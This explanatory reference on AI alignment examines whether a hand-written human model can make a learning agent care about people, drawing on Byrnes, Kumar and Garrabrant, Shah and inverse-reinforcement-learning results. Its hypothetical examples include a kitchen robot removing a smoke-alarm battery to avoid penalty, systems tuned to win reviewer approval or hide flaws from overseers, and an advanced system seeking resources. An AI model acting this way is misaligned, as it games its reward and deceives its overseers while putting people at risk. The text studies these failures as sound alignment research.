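# Using a hand-specified human model to make a learning agent care about human welfare

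## Learned world-models and the difficulty of telling an agent what a human is

A hand-specified human model is a description of people that programmers write into an artificial agent. It covers what people perceive and want, and how they choose and err. The usual alternative is to let the agent learn about people from data. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the motivations their designers intend, have considered writing the model by hand because the code would then contain an explicit item called "human". Other code could refer to that item to reward the agent when humans fare well. Steven Byrnes described roughly this proposal in 2021 and raised the main worry about it. An agent that learns about the rest of the world for itself may also learn its own model of people, and plan with that instead of the hand-written one.

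The agent discussed here is a possible design. Today's leading AI systems are language models trained on text. They contain no hand-specified human model, and whatever they represent about people came from training. In *My AGI safety research* (2024), Byrnes calls the algorithm he has in mind "rather different" from theirs, but he gives two reasons to study it. First, he says nobody yet knows what form human-level AI will take, so some people should prepare for the form that gets less attention. Second, he guessed that language models would level off before reaching human level, though he granted that they had not done so yet. Further progress in language models could prove that guess wrong, but the first reason does not depend on it.

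### The parts of the agent

The design uses model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Byrnes's *Big picture of motivation*, one of a series of posts on brain-like AI, illustrates the model-based kind with a child and a hot stove. The child gets hurt touching the stove and probably won't do it again, which is the reinforcement. The child also foresees that touching it would hurt and plans accordingly, which requires a model of the world.

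An artificial agent of this kind has four parts. The world-model represents the agent's surroundings and predicts the results of its actions. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the game-playing agent DreamerV2, describes it as a summary of past experience that can substitute for the real environment. The reward function is code that programmers write to score what happens to the agent. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes describes a slot in the source code where they can put whatever they want. The value function, which the agent learns, estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The planner compares courses of action by running them through the world-model and adding up the predicted reward.

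MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, shows the arrangement compactly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes three learned functions. The function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state, $s_0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. The function $g$ takes a state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next state, $(r_{k+1}, s_{k+1}) = g(s_k, a_k)$. The function $f$ takes a state and returns a value estimate, together with a hint about which actions deserve a look, $(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)$. A plan of $n$ steps then gets the score

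$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_n + \gamma^n v_n,$$

where $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, discounts reward that comes later.

### One decision in a kitchen

Suppose a household robot is putting plates on a shelf while a person fries onions nearby, and the oil begins to smoke. The robot's programmers built its reward function from signals they can measure: +1 for each plate that a weight sensor in the shelf registers, and −10 if the microphone picks up the smoke alarm.

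The robot first encodes what its cameras and microphone have delivered into an internal state. The planner then rolls possible courses of action forward from there. With invented figures, three steps of foresight and no discounting, the comparison might come out like this:

| Plan | Predicted reward, steps 1 to 3 | Estimated value afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep stacking plates | 1, 1, 1 | −6 | −3 |
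| Turn off the burner, then stack | 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Take the battery out of the alarm, then stack | 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 7 |

The predicted value after "keep stacking" is low because, in the robot's past data, thickening smoke tends to precede the alarm. Removing the battery scores one point higher than turning off the burner, which would bring the cook over to relight the stove and get in the way of the plates. So the robot removes the battery. Once the real reward arrives, training adjusts the predictions towards what actually happened.

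MuZero follows the same order with a far larger search. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the program encodes its observations, grows a tree of possible futures with the learned model, draws an action from the result and learns from the reward it observes. It evaluates the tips of the tree with a learned value function. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes that older search methods instead played on at random from there and used the outcome. The reward function scores only real events, and every reward inside the search is a prediction. Dreamer agents plan ahead of time by training an action-choosing network on imagined sequences, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls background planning.

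### Patterns without names

The robot's reward does not depend on the cook's safety. The programmers would like to add a term that rewards the robot when she is well, and the world-model seems like the place to find out whether she is. A robot that predicts the kitchen accurately must somehow track where her hand will go next and what happens if hot oil reaches it. But its internal state contains only numbers. The programmers can see that pattern 20,316 is active and pattern 88,052 is fading, but no pattern is labeled "person", let alone "well".

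Existing agents already learn internal states whose meaning nobody specified by hand. MuZero's internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it", according to the MuZero paper; it serves only to predict rewards, values and good actions. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, builds part of its state from discrete categories, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes. Training determines what each category stands for, even though discrete categories sound closer to a list of concepts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, reports using the same settings for every benchmark, across 2D and 3D environments and with either images or body-position readings as input. An agent can be that general because nobody has to specify what its world contains.

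Byrnes caricatures a learned world-model as a vast list of entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". He acknowledges that the architecture gives some clues. If one region of a network receives sound and another receives images, a programmer can tell an auditory pattern from a visual one. But this distinction is too coarse to be useful. The news that Xiu finds you cute involves the same kinds of data as the news that Fang does, but the two set off quite different reactions. In the kitchen, the robot picks up the cook's cry and an actor's cry on the television through the same microphone.

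The programmers also can't decide in advance which pattern number will stand for "human". Renumbering a trained network's internal units, while keeping their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't determine which unit represents what, and two training runs will generally produce different assignments. The concept may also be spread across thousands of units. Early in training it may not exist at all, as Byrnes points out in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised 2026).

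Grounding means linking a symbol or variable, such as "human", to the things in the world that it should stand for. Stevan Harnad described the difficulty of doing this in a 1990 paper, "The Symbol Grounding Problem", and returned to it in *Language Writ Large* (2024). He was concerned with programs that manipulate symbols by formal rules, because nothing in that process connects the word "red" to anything red. The robot's patterns, by contrast, are already connected to the world through the camera and microphone, but they aren't linked to the word in the programmers' code. A hand-written item called "human" starts with a name and no connection to any actual person.

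Better prediction does not close this gap, because it makes the learned patterns more accurate without labeling what they represent. The programmers could instead use an outside signal that usually accompanies well-being, such as a smile in view of the camera or a press of a thank-you button on the robot's chest. But the agent could then learn to produce the signal without improving anyone's well-being, much as someone can silence a smoke alarm by removing its battery.

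Developers could also train the robot first and look for the right pattern afterwards. This would rely on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Byrnes is in favour of interpretability but warns against relying on it alone. Some entries in the world-model may resist description, there are millions of them, they keep changing as the agent learns, and a developer who pauses to check them will lose ground to one who doesn't. Most of these problems concern reading the entire model. Finding the patterns that track one cook is a smaller job, but those patterns also keep changing as the agent learns, so a reference that is correct at first may become wrong within months.

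### Knowing and caring

Even if the programmers found the pattern, the robot's predictions about the cook would not by themselves make it favor one action over another. Its world-model may predict that hot oil will burn her hand in two seconds, but the reward and value estimates determine whether that prediction raises or lowers a plan's score. If the programmers reversed the sign of the reward for her well-being, the same accurate predictions would help the robot cause the burn.

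Byrnes uses MuZero to illustrate that knowledge alone doesn't give an agent a motive. If its reward is fixed at zero, it will emit random actions forever, and "it won't start fighting for justice". The example is slightly off because MuZero trains its model only to predict reward, value and policy, so with no reward it would not learn much about the world either. DreamerV3 is a clearer example. Part of its training consists of reconstructing what it observes, so with a reward of zero it could still become good at predicting the kitchen, including the cook, but those predictions would give it no reason to prefer one action over another.

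Byrnes also appeals to Hume's law, the thesis that statements about what ought to be can't be derived solely from statements about what is. He acknowledges that not everyone accepts it. The engineering point doesn't depend on the thesis, since predictions and scores come from different parts of the program.

In people, too, registering someone's feelings is separate from caring about their welfare. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025), Byrnes suggests that noticing another person's feeling sets off a brief, involuntary echo of it in the observer. Sometimes concern follows, but in envy the other person's happiness makes the observer unhappy, and in schadenfreude their misery pleases the observer. The echo is a hypothesis about the brain, but envy and schadenfreude are familiar whether or not it is correct. Likewise, a hand-written human model, however accurate,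 does not help the cook until someone connects it to the reward.

### Written, learned and mixed world-models

The naming problem is worse when an agent learns its world-model than when programmers supply it. Early roboticists wrote their robots' world-models by hand. The robots had few sensors, fixed rules turned the readings into facts about the room, and the programmers typed in whatever the sensors could not detect. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, also plans with a supplied model, the rules of the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the game engine computes the exact next position from the current position and a legal move. Everything in such a model has a name. A programmer who wanted AlphaZero's search to favour positions in which it still had its queen could add that preference in one line of code, because the board representation marks which piece is the queen.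 MuZero keeps the search but learns the model, and its hidden state has no labelled queen for that line to refer to.

Programmers can write a complete model of chess by hand because its rules fit on a page. Nobody has such rules for a kitchen, and a robot that could represent only what its programmers had thought of couldn't cope with an unfamiliar gadget. A robot that learns its own model can represent new objects, but the parts of that model don't come with names, so its programmers can't simply look up which part represents a human.

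A mixed model combines hand-specified and learned parts. In a causal graph, which represents the world as variables and the influences between them, a programmer can write some of the influences by hand and leave the rest to be learned in training. This is routine when the designers know the variables beforehand, but harder when the agent has to add its own. The added variables have no labels, and nothing in ordinary training prevents them from representing something a hand-written variable already represents. A hand-specified human model inside an otherwise learned world-model is an example of this harder case.

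Byrnes expects by default that advanced agents will learn their world-models from scratch, based on his reading of the human brain. He defines a system as learning from scratch if its outputs start out no more useful than chance and improve only through learning. Such a system can have innate architecture and learning rules, but not innate knowledge of what a face or a person is. He puts the cortex, striatum and cerebellum in this class, which together make up over 90 per cent of the brain by volume, and excludes the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he locates the innate drives. His evidence includes research attributing newborn behaviour mainly to regions below the cortex, the similarity of the cortex from one area to the next, and the apparently random fine wiring of some input layers, whose signals other circuits could use only after learning what they mean. But he says most of his confidence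 comes from how well the assumption has helped him explain other things, which is hard for an outsider to check.

The hypothesis is contested. Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a supporter, at least for the cortex, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part a "remarkable synthesis". As opponents he lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whose tradition holds that the mind has built-in specialised modules. Byrnes is unsure how far his view is from the mainstream, since few neuroscientists have put the question in his terms.

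If the cortex does come with some concept of a person, then evolution has already combined a learned world-model with a supplied human model, as the proposal would, and the result works well enough for people to care about one another. If Byrnes is right that it doesn't, people care about one another without a supplied model. In either case, engineers can build agents that learn their world-models from scratch, since MuZero and DreamerV3 already do.

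## The proposal and the assumptions it needs

Byrnes proposed the hand-specified human model in 2021, in a post about what he planned to work on next. He thought it might be useful to write some parts of an agent's world-model by hand, and people were the obvious candidate. The programmer would declare that the world contains things called humans, that each is roughly separable from its surroundings, and that each is imperfectly rational in some stated way. The reward code could then refer to these items.

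He presented this as an open problem, and none of the immediate tasks he set himself in the post addressed it. In a note added five months later, he said he had spent most of his time on other things. The proposal consists of a few paragraphs and a discussion with readers, so anyone assessing it has to fill in many details.

### What the programmers would write

Byrnes calls a person who is separable from her surroundings "cartesian", after René Descartes, who thought of the mind as distinct from the physical world. In a cartesian model, perceptions come in, actions go out, and nothing else affects how the person makes decisions. That makes a person fairly easy to write as code, but it leaves out direct physical effects on her decision-making. Wine changes how the cook makes decisions without giving her any information, so a robot with a strictly cartesian model would expect her to handle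 a knife as well after four glasses as after none.

"Imperfectly rational" means that the model includes a rule for how people's wants lead to their actions, including their mistakes. For example, the rule might be that people are more likely to choose better options but don't always do so.

With such a model in place, the programmers of the kitchen robot could add a term to its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{plates}} + R_{\text{alarm}} + w \sum_{i \in H} u_i$$

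Here $H$ is the set of things the robot classes as human, $u_i$ is how well person $i$ is doing according to the supplied model, and $w$ is the weight the programmers give to people's welfare. This formula is one simple way of doing what Byrnes describes, though he did not write it himself. In the earlier example, taking the battery out of the smoke alarm scored 7 and turning off the burner scored 6. Suppose that removing the battery brings a one-in-ten chance of a fire that would lower the cook's $u$ by 40, and that $w$ is 1. The expected loss is 4 points, so that plan's score drops to 3 and the robot turns off the burner. The robot uses the learned part of its world-model to predict the fire and the hand-written part to predict how the fire would affect the cook.

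### Byrnes's three questions

Byrnes asked how programmers could insert small hand-written pieces into an otherwise learned world-model, how to get those pieces into the right place, and how to stop the agent from ignoring the supplied human model and building a parallel one from scratch.

Insertion is difficult because the two parts have to exchange information. To predict what the cook will do, the supplied model needs data on where she is standing and what she can see. The robot has this information only as numbered patterns, so somebody has to build a way to translate them into a form the model can use.

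For the other two questions, Byrnes gave an example from mathematics in the discussion under his post. Imagine that programmers have given a robot millions of labelled items, one of them called "infinite series". As the robot learns, it adds unlabelled items of its own, perhaps one for a new chess tactic and one for the piece of styrofoam stuck to its leg. When it comes across an infinite series, it might use the supplied item or make a new one. It has more reason to make a new one once it has learned things about infinite series that the supplied item cannot represent. It might also start using the supplied item for something else. Koen Holtman replied that engineers routinely build such mixed models, but Byrnes doubted that their methods would carry over to an agent like this.

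### What value learning takes for granted

Byrnes also remarked that much of the work on value learning seems to assume that programmers can tell an AI how to model a human. In value learning, an AI works out what people want, so that nobody has to write it down. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, starts from a record of what someone did and looks for wants that would explain it. To do this, the program needs a human model that specifies which events were the person's actions, what else she could have done, what she knew at the time, and how her wants lead to her choices.

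Suppose the robot watches the cook soak lentils. Nothing in its unlabelled patterns marks the soaking as something she did on purpose. Until something does, the robot has no record of her choices from which to infer what she wants. Byrnes's example was Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 research agenda, in which an AI learns people's values from their demonstrations or teaching. Kosoy replied that a special channel for a person's actions might be enough.

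If Byrnes is right about this, the same difficulty affects any method that infers what people want from their behaviour. Such a method contains a human model somewhere, and if the agent learns its own world-model, someone has to connect the two models.

### Five assumptions

The assumptions below would have to be true for a hand-specified model to make an agent care about people. They are this reference's own analysis, as Byrnes did not list them. Each comes with a case in which only that assumption fails.

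1. The supplied model describes people accurately enough. Suppose that people in the model notice everything within their reach. The robot sets a hot pan down beside the cook, who is looking at her phone. It recognises her as human, plans with the model and earns reward for keeping her unhurt. But it predicts that she will avoid the pan, so it gives no warning.

2. The agent applies the model to all humans and to nothing else. A robot might get everything right about the cook and also apply the model to a teddy bear on a kitchen chair. When smoke fills the room, it carries out the bear, which is nearer, before it helps her. The opposite mistake, such as overlooking a toddler on the floor, would leave a person out of the reward altogether.

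3. The agent's predictions and plans about people run through the model. Say the robot has learned patterns of its own that predict where the cook will walk and when she will slip, and it uses these to decide when to mop. The supplied model would count a fall as harm, but the planner never consults it, so the score for mopping now includes nothing about her fall. The penalty arrives only once she is on the floor.

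4. The quantity that earns reward tracks welfare. The programmers might reward the robot whenever the cook gets what she wants at that moment. She is trying to give up smoking, and the model correctly predicts that she will want a cigarette after dinner and be sorry afterwards. The robot fetches the cigarettes.

5. All of this stays true as the agent learns. On the day of delivery, the robot finds the cook by means of learned patterns that respond to her, and everything works. Further training reorganises the patterns, and by spring they respond to her red apron. The robot now looks after the apron on its hook while she works at the stove without it.

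Byrnes's questions mostly concern whether the model gets attached to the right things and whether the agent uses it. Even with good answers, the description could still be inaccurate and the reward could still be a poor measure of welfare. Accuracy alone is a serious obstacle. Filan (2020), introducing a podcast interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, noted that people are not optimal at achieving their goals. Programmers could in principle code in exactly how people fall short, but nobody knows exactly how they do. Shah had tried to get an AI to learn people's errors and goals at the same time.

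The proposal needs all five assumptions to hold. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be about a third. But they are unlikely to be independent. For example, the less accurate the supplied model is, the more an agent can improve its predictions by learning its own patterns, so the agent is more likely to bypass the model if the accuracy assumption fails.

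### The case for leaving people out

Some researchers would prefer early advanced systems to have no model of people, whether hand-written or learned. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI alignment, called for more work on safe designs that do without one. Their term "human model" covers hand-written models, learned models of what people want or approve of, and systems that imitate people.

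Kumar and Garrabrant begin with the problem of checking an AI's work. Suppose a system designs public transport for a new city, and its developers test it on invented cities and find the designs sensible. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the system could not have aimed to make it look good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that impresses the reviewers but serves passengers badly. They compare this with studying past tests instead of the material.

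They grant that leaving out human models would not remove the problem completely. Developers who reject strange designs and adjust the system will, over many rounds, favour versions whose flaws they can't see. But this selection happens only between versions. A system with a human model can search for whatever will win approval every time it looks for an answer, which they consider much worse.

This argument applies to a hand-specified model, because a description of what people perceive and how they err can also be used to predict what they will overlook. If the kitchen robot earns reward for the cook's satisfaction, it can use the description to work out which dirty plates she won't notice.

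Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs, because a system that has information about what people want can go wrong in worse ways than one that doesn't. For instance, if someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a system built to promote human welfare, the agent would seek out harm. OpenAI ran into a mild version of this while training its language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A bug reversed the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed a second term in a way that kept the language natural. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model soon learned from their ratings to produce nothing else.

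An accurate model of human psychology would also help a faulty system deceive its operators or hide what it was doing. And if a system cares about people, outsiders can try to control it by threatening to harm them. One reader pointed out that this second risk doesn't depend on bugs, since anyone with goals can be threatened.

Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two speculative worries. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might develop parts that pursue their own aims. They think human modelling makes the second problem only slightly more likely. Both worries apply more to a rich learned model than to a few pages of hand-written code.

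They acknowledge the drawbacks of their alternative. Human preferences are the main source of information about what would be useful, so it is unclear how to use a system that lacks this information. Transport exists for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Turning a vague request into an exact specification also seems to require some understanding of the person who made it. Another reader observed that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of goals a system might pursue, so a system that reliably does what people want must have learned a great deal about them.

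Kumar and Garrabrant do not regard their arguments as decisive. They advise modeling people very well or not at all, and choosing between the two early, in a passage that MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019) quoted. A hand-specified model fits this advice poorly because it is bound to simplify. It would give an agent some of the knowledge it needs to mislead people and still get much about them wrong.

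### Garrabrant's debate with Shah

Two years later, Garrabrant defended the idea in a debate with Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, and MIRI's *August 2021 Newsletter* (2021) called the issue one of the central questions in alignment strategy.

By this time Garrabrant had a different main reason for his view. The 2019 essay had claimed that, in the space of possible designs, a system that models people is close to one that manipulates them. A reader had objected that a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes will go unsolved is nowhere near building a machine that commits the perfect crime. In the debate, Garrabrant explained that he meant closeness from an overseer's point of view. According to Bensinger's transcript, he thought that twenty years of hard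 work might let researchers tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that was thinking about humans meant to manipulate them. If he is right, the only rule overseers can enforce is a ban on thinking about people at all. The police example is much less of a problem for this version of the claim, because anyone can inspect a simple statistical model.

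Garrabrant had in mind an AI that does only science and engineering. He suggested that such an AI might be possible to build without human models, might be powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe from other AI, and might be safer than the alternatives. He didn't think it likely that all three were true, but he thought it likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about each part.

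Shah first replied that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task. An AI for physics needs little information about people, even if people train it, while an AI for marketing needs a lot. He favoured steering AI towards tasks that need little. But he also wanted people to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and Garrabrant argued that such oversight would itself give the system information about its overseers. Shah accepted this and said he hadn't appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, and add perhaps 1 per cent in a marketing system.

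Shah still thought human oversight was worth having, since a system that learned to reason without it might reason in ways nobody had intended. He judged a plan based on oversight to be more than a hundred times as likely to work as one that avoided human models. Much of his disagreement with Garrabrant came from how well each expected oversight to work. Shah was fairly optimistic and wanted to improve the approach most of the field was already taking. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every plan, which made him more willing to explore one whose risks nobody yet understood.

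Byrnes asked from the audience how an AI that couldn't interact with people could compete with others or do much to solve the alignment problem. Garrabrant had suggested using it to develop brain scanning, but admitted he had no good story that fitted physics as it exists today. Shah agreed that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. A household robot couldn't follow Garrabrant's advice. It has to predict the cook's movements to avoid bumping into her, so it will learn about her whether or not anyone supplies a model. A hand-written model adds to the risk of manipulation only if it contains something the robot wouldn't have learned anyway.

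Shah also doubted that a science-only system would stay ignorant of people. He agreed that it might be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than humans, because it couldn't plot against people it knew nothing about. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including the people in it. It could very quickly build a detailed model of them, and its developers would have given it no reason to care about them.

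## How well a human can be described by hand

The first of the five assumptions is that programmers can describe people accurately enough. The best evidence comes from inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers have studied how errors in the rule linking people's wants to their actions affect the inferred wants.

### The standard formula

The most familiar rule is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality. A person who faces several options picks option $a$ with probability

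$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here $U(a)$ is how much the person values option $a$. The sum runs over all her options $b$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses the option she values most. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing that option. If tea is worth 1 more to the cook than coffee, she picks tea 73 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and over 99 per cent of the time at $\beta = 5$.

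Many choices matter mostly for what they lead to. For these, we replace $U(a)$ with $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward the person can expect if she takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses as well as possible from then on. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) names two common alternative models. In one, called optimality, people always choose a best option. In the other, people get a bonus for keeping their choices unpredictable, on top of whatever else they want. All three models treat people as fairly good at getting what they want.

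Inverse reinforcement learning runs the formula backwards, looking for the values of $U$ that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two options, the answer fits on one line:

$$U(a) - U(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

### The cook who wants to quit

Suppose the cook wants to quit smoking but lights a cigarette 80 per cent of the time when she could. She smokes four times as often as she abstains, so at $\beta = 1$ the robot infers that smoking is worth $\ln 4 = 1.39$ more to her than abstaining. At $\beta = 5$ it infers a difference of 0.28.

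Lowering $\beta$ to account for erratic behavior makes the inference worse. At $\beta = 0.1$ the inferred difference is 13.9, because someone who chooses that erratically would have to like smoking very much to do it so often. No positive $\beta$ changes the sign of the difference. The optimality rule also gives the wrong answer. An optimal chooser who sometimes smokes and sometimes abstains must value the two equally, so the robot would conclude that she is indifferent.

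To get the sign right, the programmers have to put the habit into the model. They could add a pull $h$ towards lighting up that has nothing to do with how much she values it:

$$P(\text{smoke}) \propto e^{\beta U(\text{smoke}) + h}, \qquad P(\text{abstain}) \propto e^{\beta U(\text{abstain})}$$

The inferred difference is then $(\ln 4 - h)/\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ and $h = 2.4$, it is −1.01, and the robot correctly infers that she would rather not smoke. With $h = 1$, it is 0.39, and the robot still buys her cigarettes. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the programmers cannot use it to determine which value of $h$ is right.

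Skalse and Abate proved exactly which mistakes a noisy-rationality model can tolerate. Their result assumes that the program has unlimited observations and is given correct information about the person's surroundings and how heavily she discounts the future. The program will then identify the best way for her to act if, in every situation, she takes the best option more often than any other. How she spreads her mistakes over the remaining options makes no difference. People probably meet this lenient condition in much of ordinary life, but the cook at her ashtray doesn't, and people like her most need the robot to interpret their behavior correctly.

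A robot often needs to learn more than which option is best, since that option may be unavailable. If it has to rank all the ways a person could behave, noisy rationality is robust only to an error in $\beta$, and the optimality rule is not robust to any error.

### Wants and mistakes in the same record

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot cannot work out $h$ just by watching the cook, however long it watches. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and so contains all her habits and biases. They assume that the robot already knows her policy $\pi$ perfectly, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, and only has to find the pair for which $p(R) = \pi$.

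Every reward function $R$ belongs to some pair that fits, because one can choose a planner that ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It implies that whatever the robot does on the cook's behalf, some set of wants fits everything she has ever done and makes the robot's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible. They regard this as an instance of Hume's law, with her behaviour as the "is" and her wants as the "ought".

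Scientists always have more than one theory that fits their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. A planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. These are some of the explanations that fit the cook equally well:

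| What she wants | How she chooses | Length of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants | Near the minimum |
| To do, at each moment, exactly what she does | She takes the best immediate option | Near the minimum |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does | She takes the worst immediate option | Near the minimum |
| Health, good food, company | Sensibly, with habits and biases | Probably much longer |
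| The opposite of health, good food and company | As the person in the row above would if her wants were reversed | About the same as the row above |

Running the planner on the reward function always gives back $\pi$, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than a description of $\pi$. The first three explanations contain little besides $\pi$, so they are close to this limit. The fourth, the one people would accept, also has to include the strength of every bias, which can't be determined from $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of such people would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when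 they hear an opposing argument.

The claim that the sensible explanation is much longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The short lengths in the first three rows hold for any reasonable programming language, though someone could design a strange language in which the right answer takes one character. The last row is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity gives the robot almost no reason to prefer the cook's wants to their exact opposite.

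If the robot asked her, she would say that she wants to quit. Speaking is part of her behavior, so $\pi$ already includes this answer. The robot can use the answer as evidence of what she wants only if somebody supplies the sensible assumption that people usually know what they want and say so honestly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's head. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a strong hand. She calls, so the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites. An observer who could read the procedure in her head would see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer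 would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, which is the grounding problem again.

People judge one another's wants all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these do not come from observation alone. This favours a hand-specified human model, which would be one way to give a robot the assumptions that data cannot supply. A learned model that predicted the cook's every move would still leave open whether she wanted to smoke. But if the programmers choose the wrong $h$, no amount of watching her will expose the mistake.

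### When small errors stay small

Nobody will get $h$ exactly right. The programmers can only hope that a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong conclusions about what people want. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether this is true in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, and found one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

A list of numbers, $\theta$, describes what a person wants. The program picks the $\theta$ that makes the recorded choices most probable under its model of the person. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the model's error. It is zero when the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities differ more from the true ones.

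The discouraging theorem covers choices along a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model, any record of choices and any margin, however small, there is a possible person whose wants the program gets badly wrong, with a squared error in $\theta$ more than half the largest possible. This person differs from the model by less than that margin in every situation, and their most likely choices are the recorded ones.

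In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees her pick 0.9 and infers that she likes high numbers. In fact she likes numbers near 0, but she is also enormously attracted to a tiny interval around 0.9. The interval is so narrow that it hardly changes her overall probabilities, but it contains the one choice the robot saw. Hong and colleagues doubt that real people are like this, since the bias has to match the recorded actions exactly.

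The encouraging theorem rules out such people with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if one plots the logarithm of the probability of an action against the possible values of $\theta$, the curve has to bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. In everyday terms, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. If the condition holds for the real person and for the model, then

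$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\!\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \right]$$

The left side is the average squared gap between the inferred wants $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side is the divergence between the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ and the model $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations $s$ that she gets into. If the programmers halve this divergence, they halve the upper limit on the average squared gap.

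That limit can still be very loose. Hong and colleagues also calculated how large the divergence can get when the model has the wrong discount factor, the number $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards. If a person has five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a true discount factor of 0.8, but the model uses 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of up to 50, at which the person would be acting nothing like the model.

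Their experiments went better than this worst case. In the first set, a simulated person crossed a grid towards a goal of unknown value. She could stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and she had to avoid lava on ground where 30 per cent of moves went astray. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. The simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or were still learning the game.

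Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity, and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a model of a near-optimal player and gradually mixed in the imitation. As the model came closer to the real players, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and a small error in the model never produced a large error in that position.

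These results give a programmer some reason for hope, but the tests were easy in two ways. The program had to infer only one number in each test, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. And with the human players, every change to the model moved it straight towards the truth. A programmer who adds a habit to a model that still leaves out people's false beliefs can't be sure that the change brings the model closer to the truth.

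The theorem also doesn't protect the cook, because it covers only small errors and the model's error about her is large. If abstaining really is worth 1 more to her than smoking, noisy rationality at $\beta = 1$ predicts that she will smoke 27 per cent of the time, but she smokes 80 per cent of the time.

### A disagreement about what counts as close

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that for a very wide class of models, including noisy rationality, even tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred wants.

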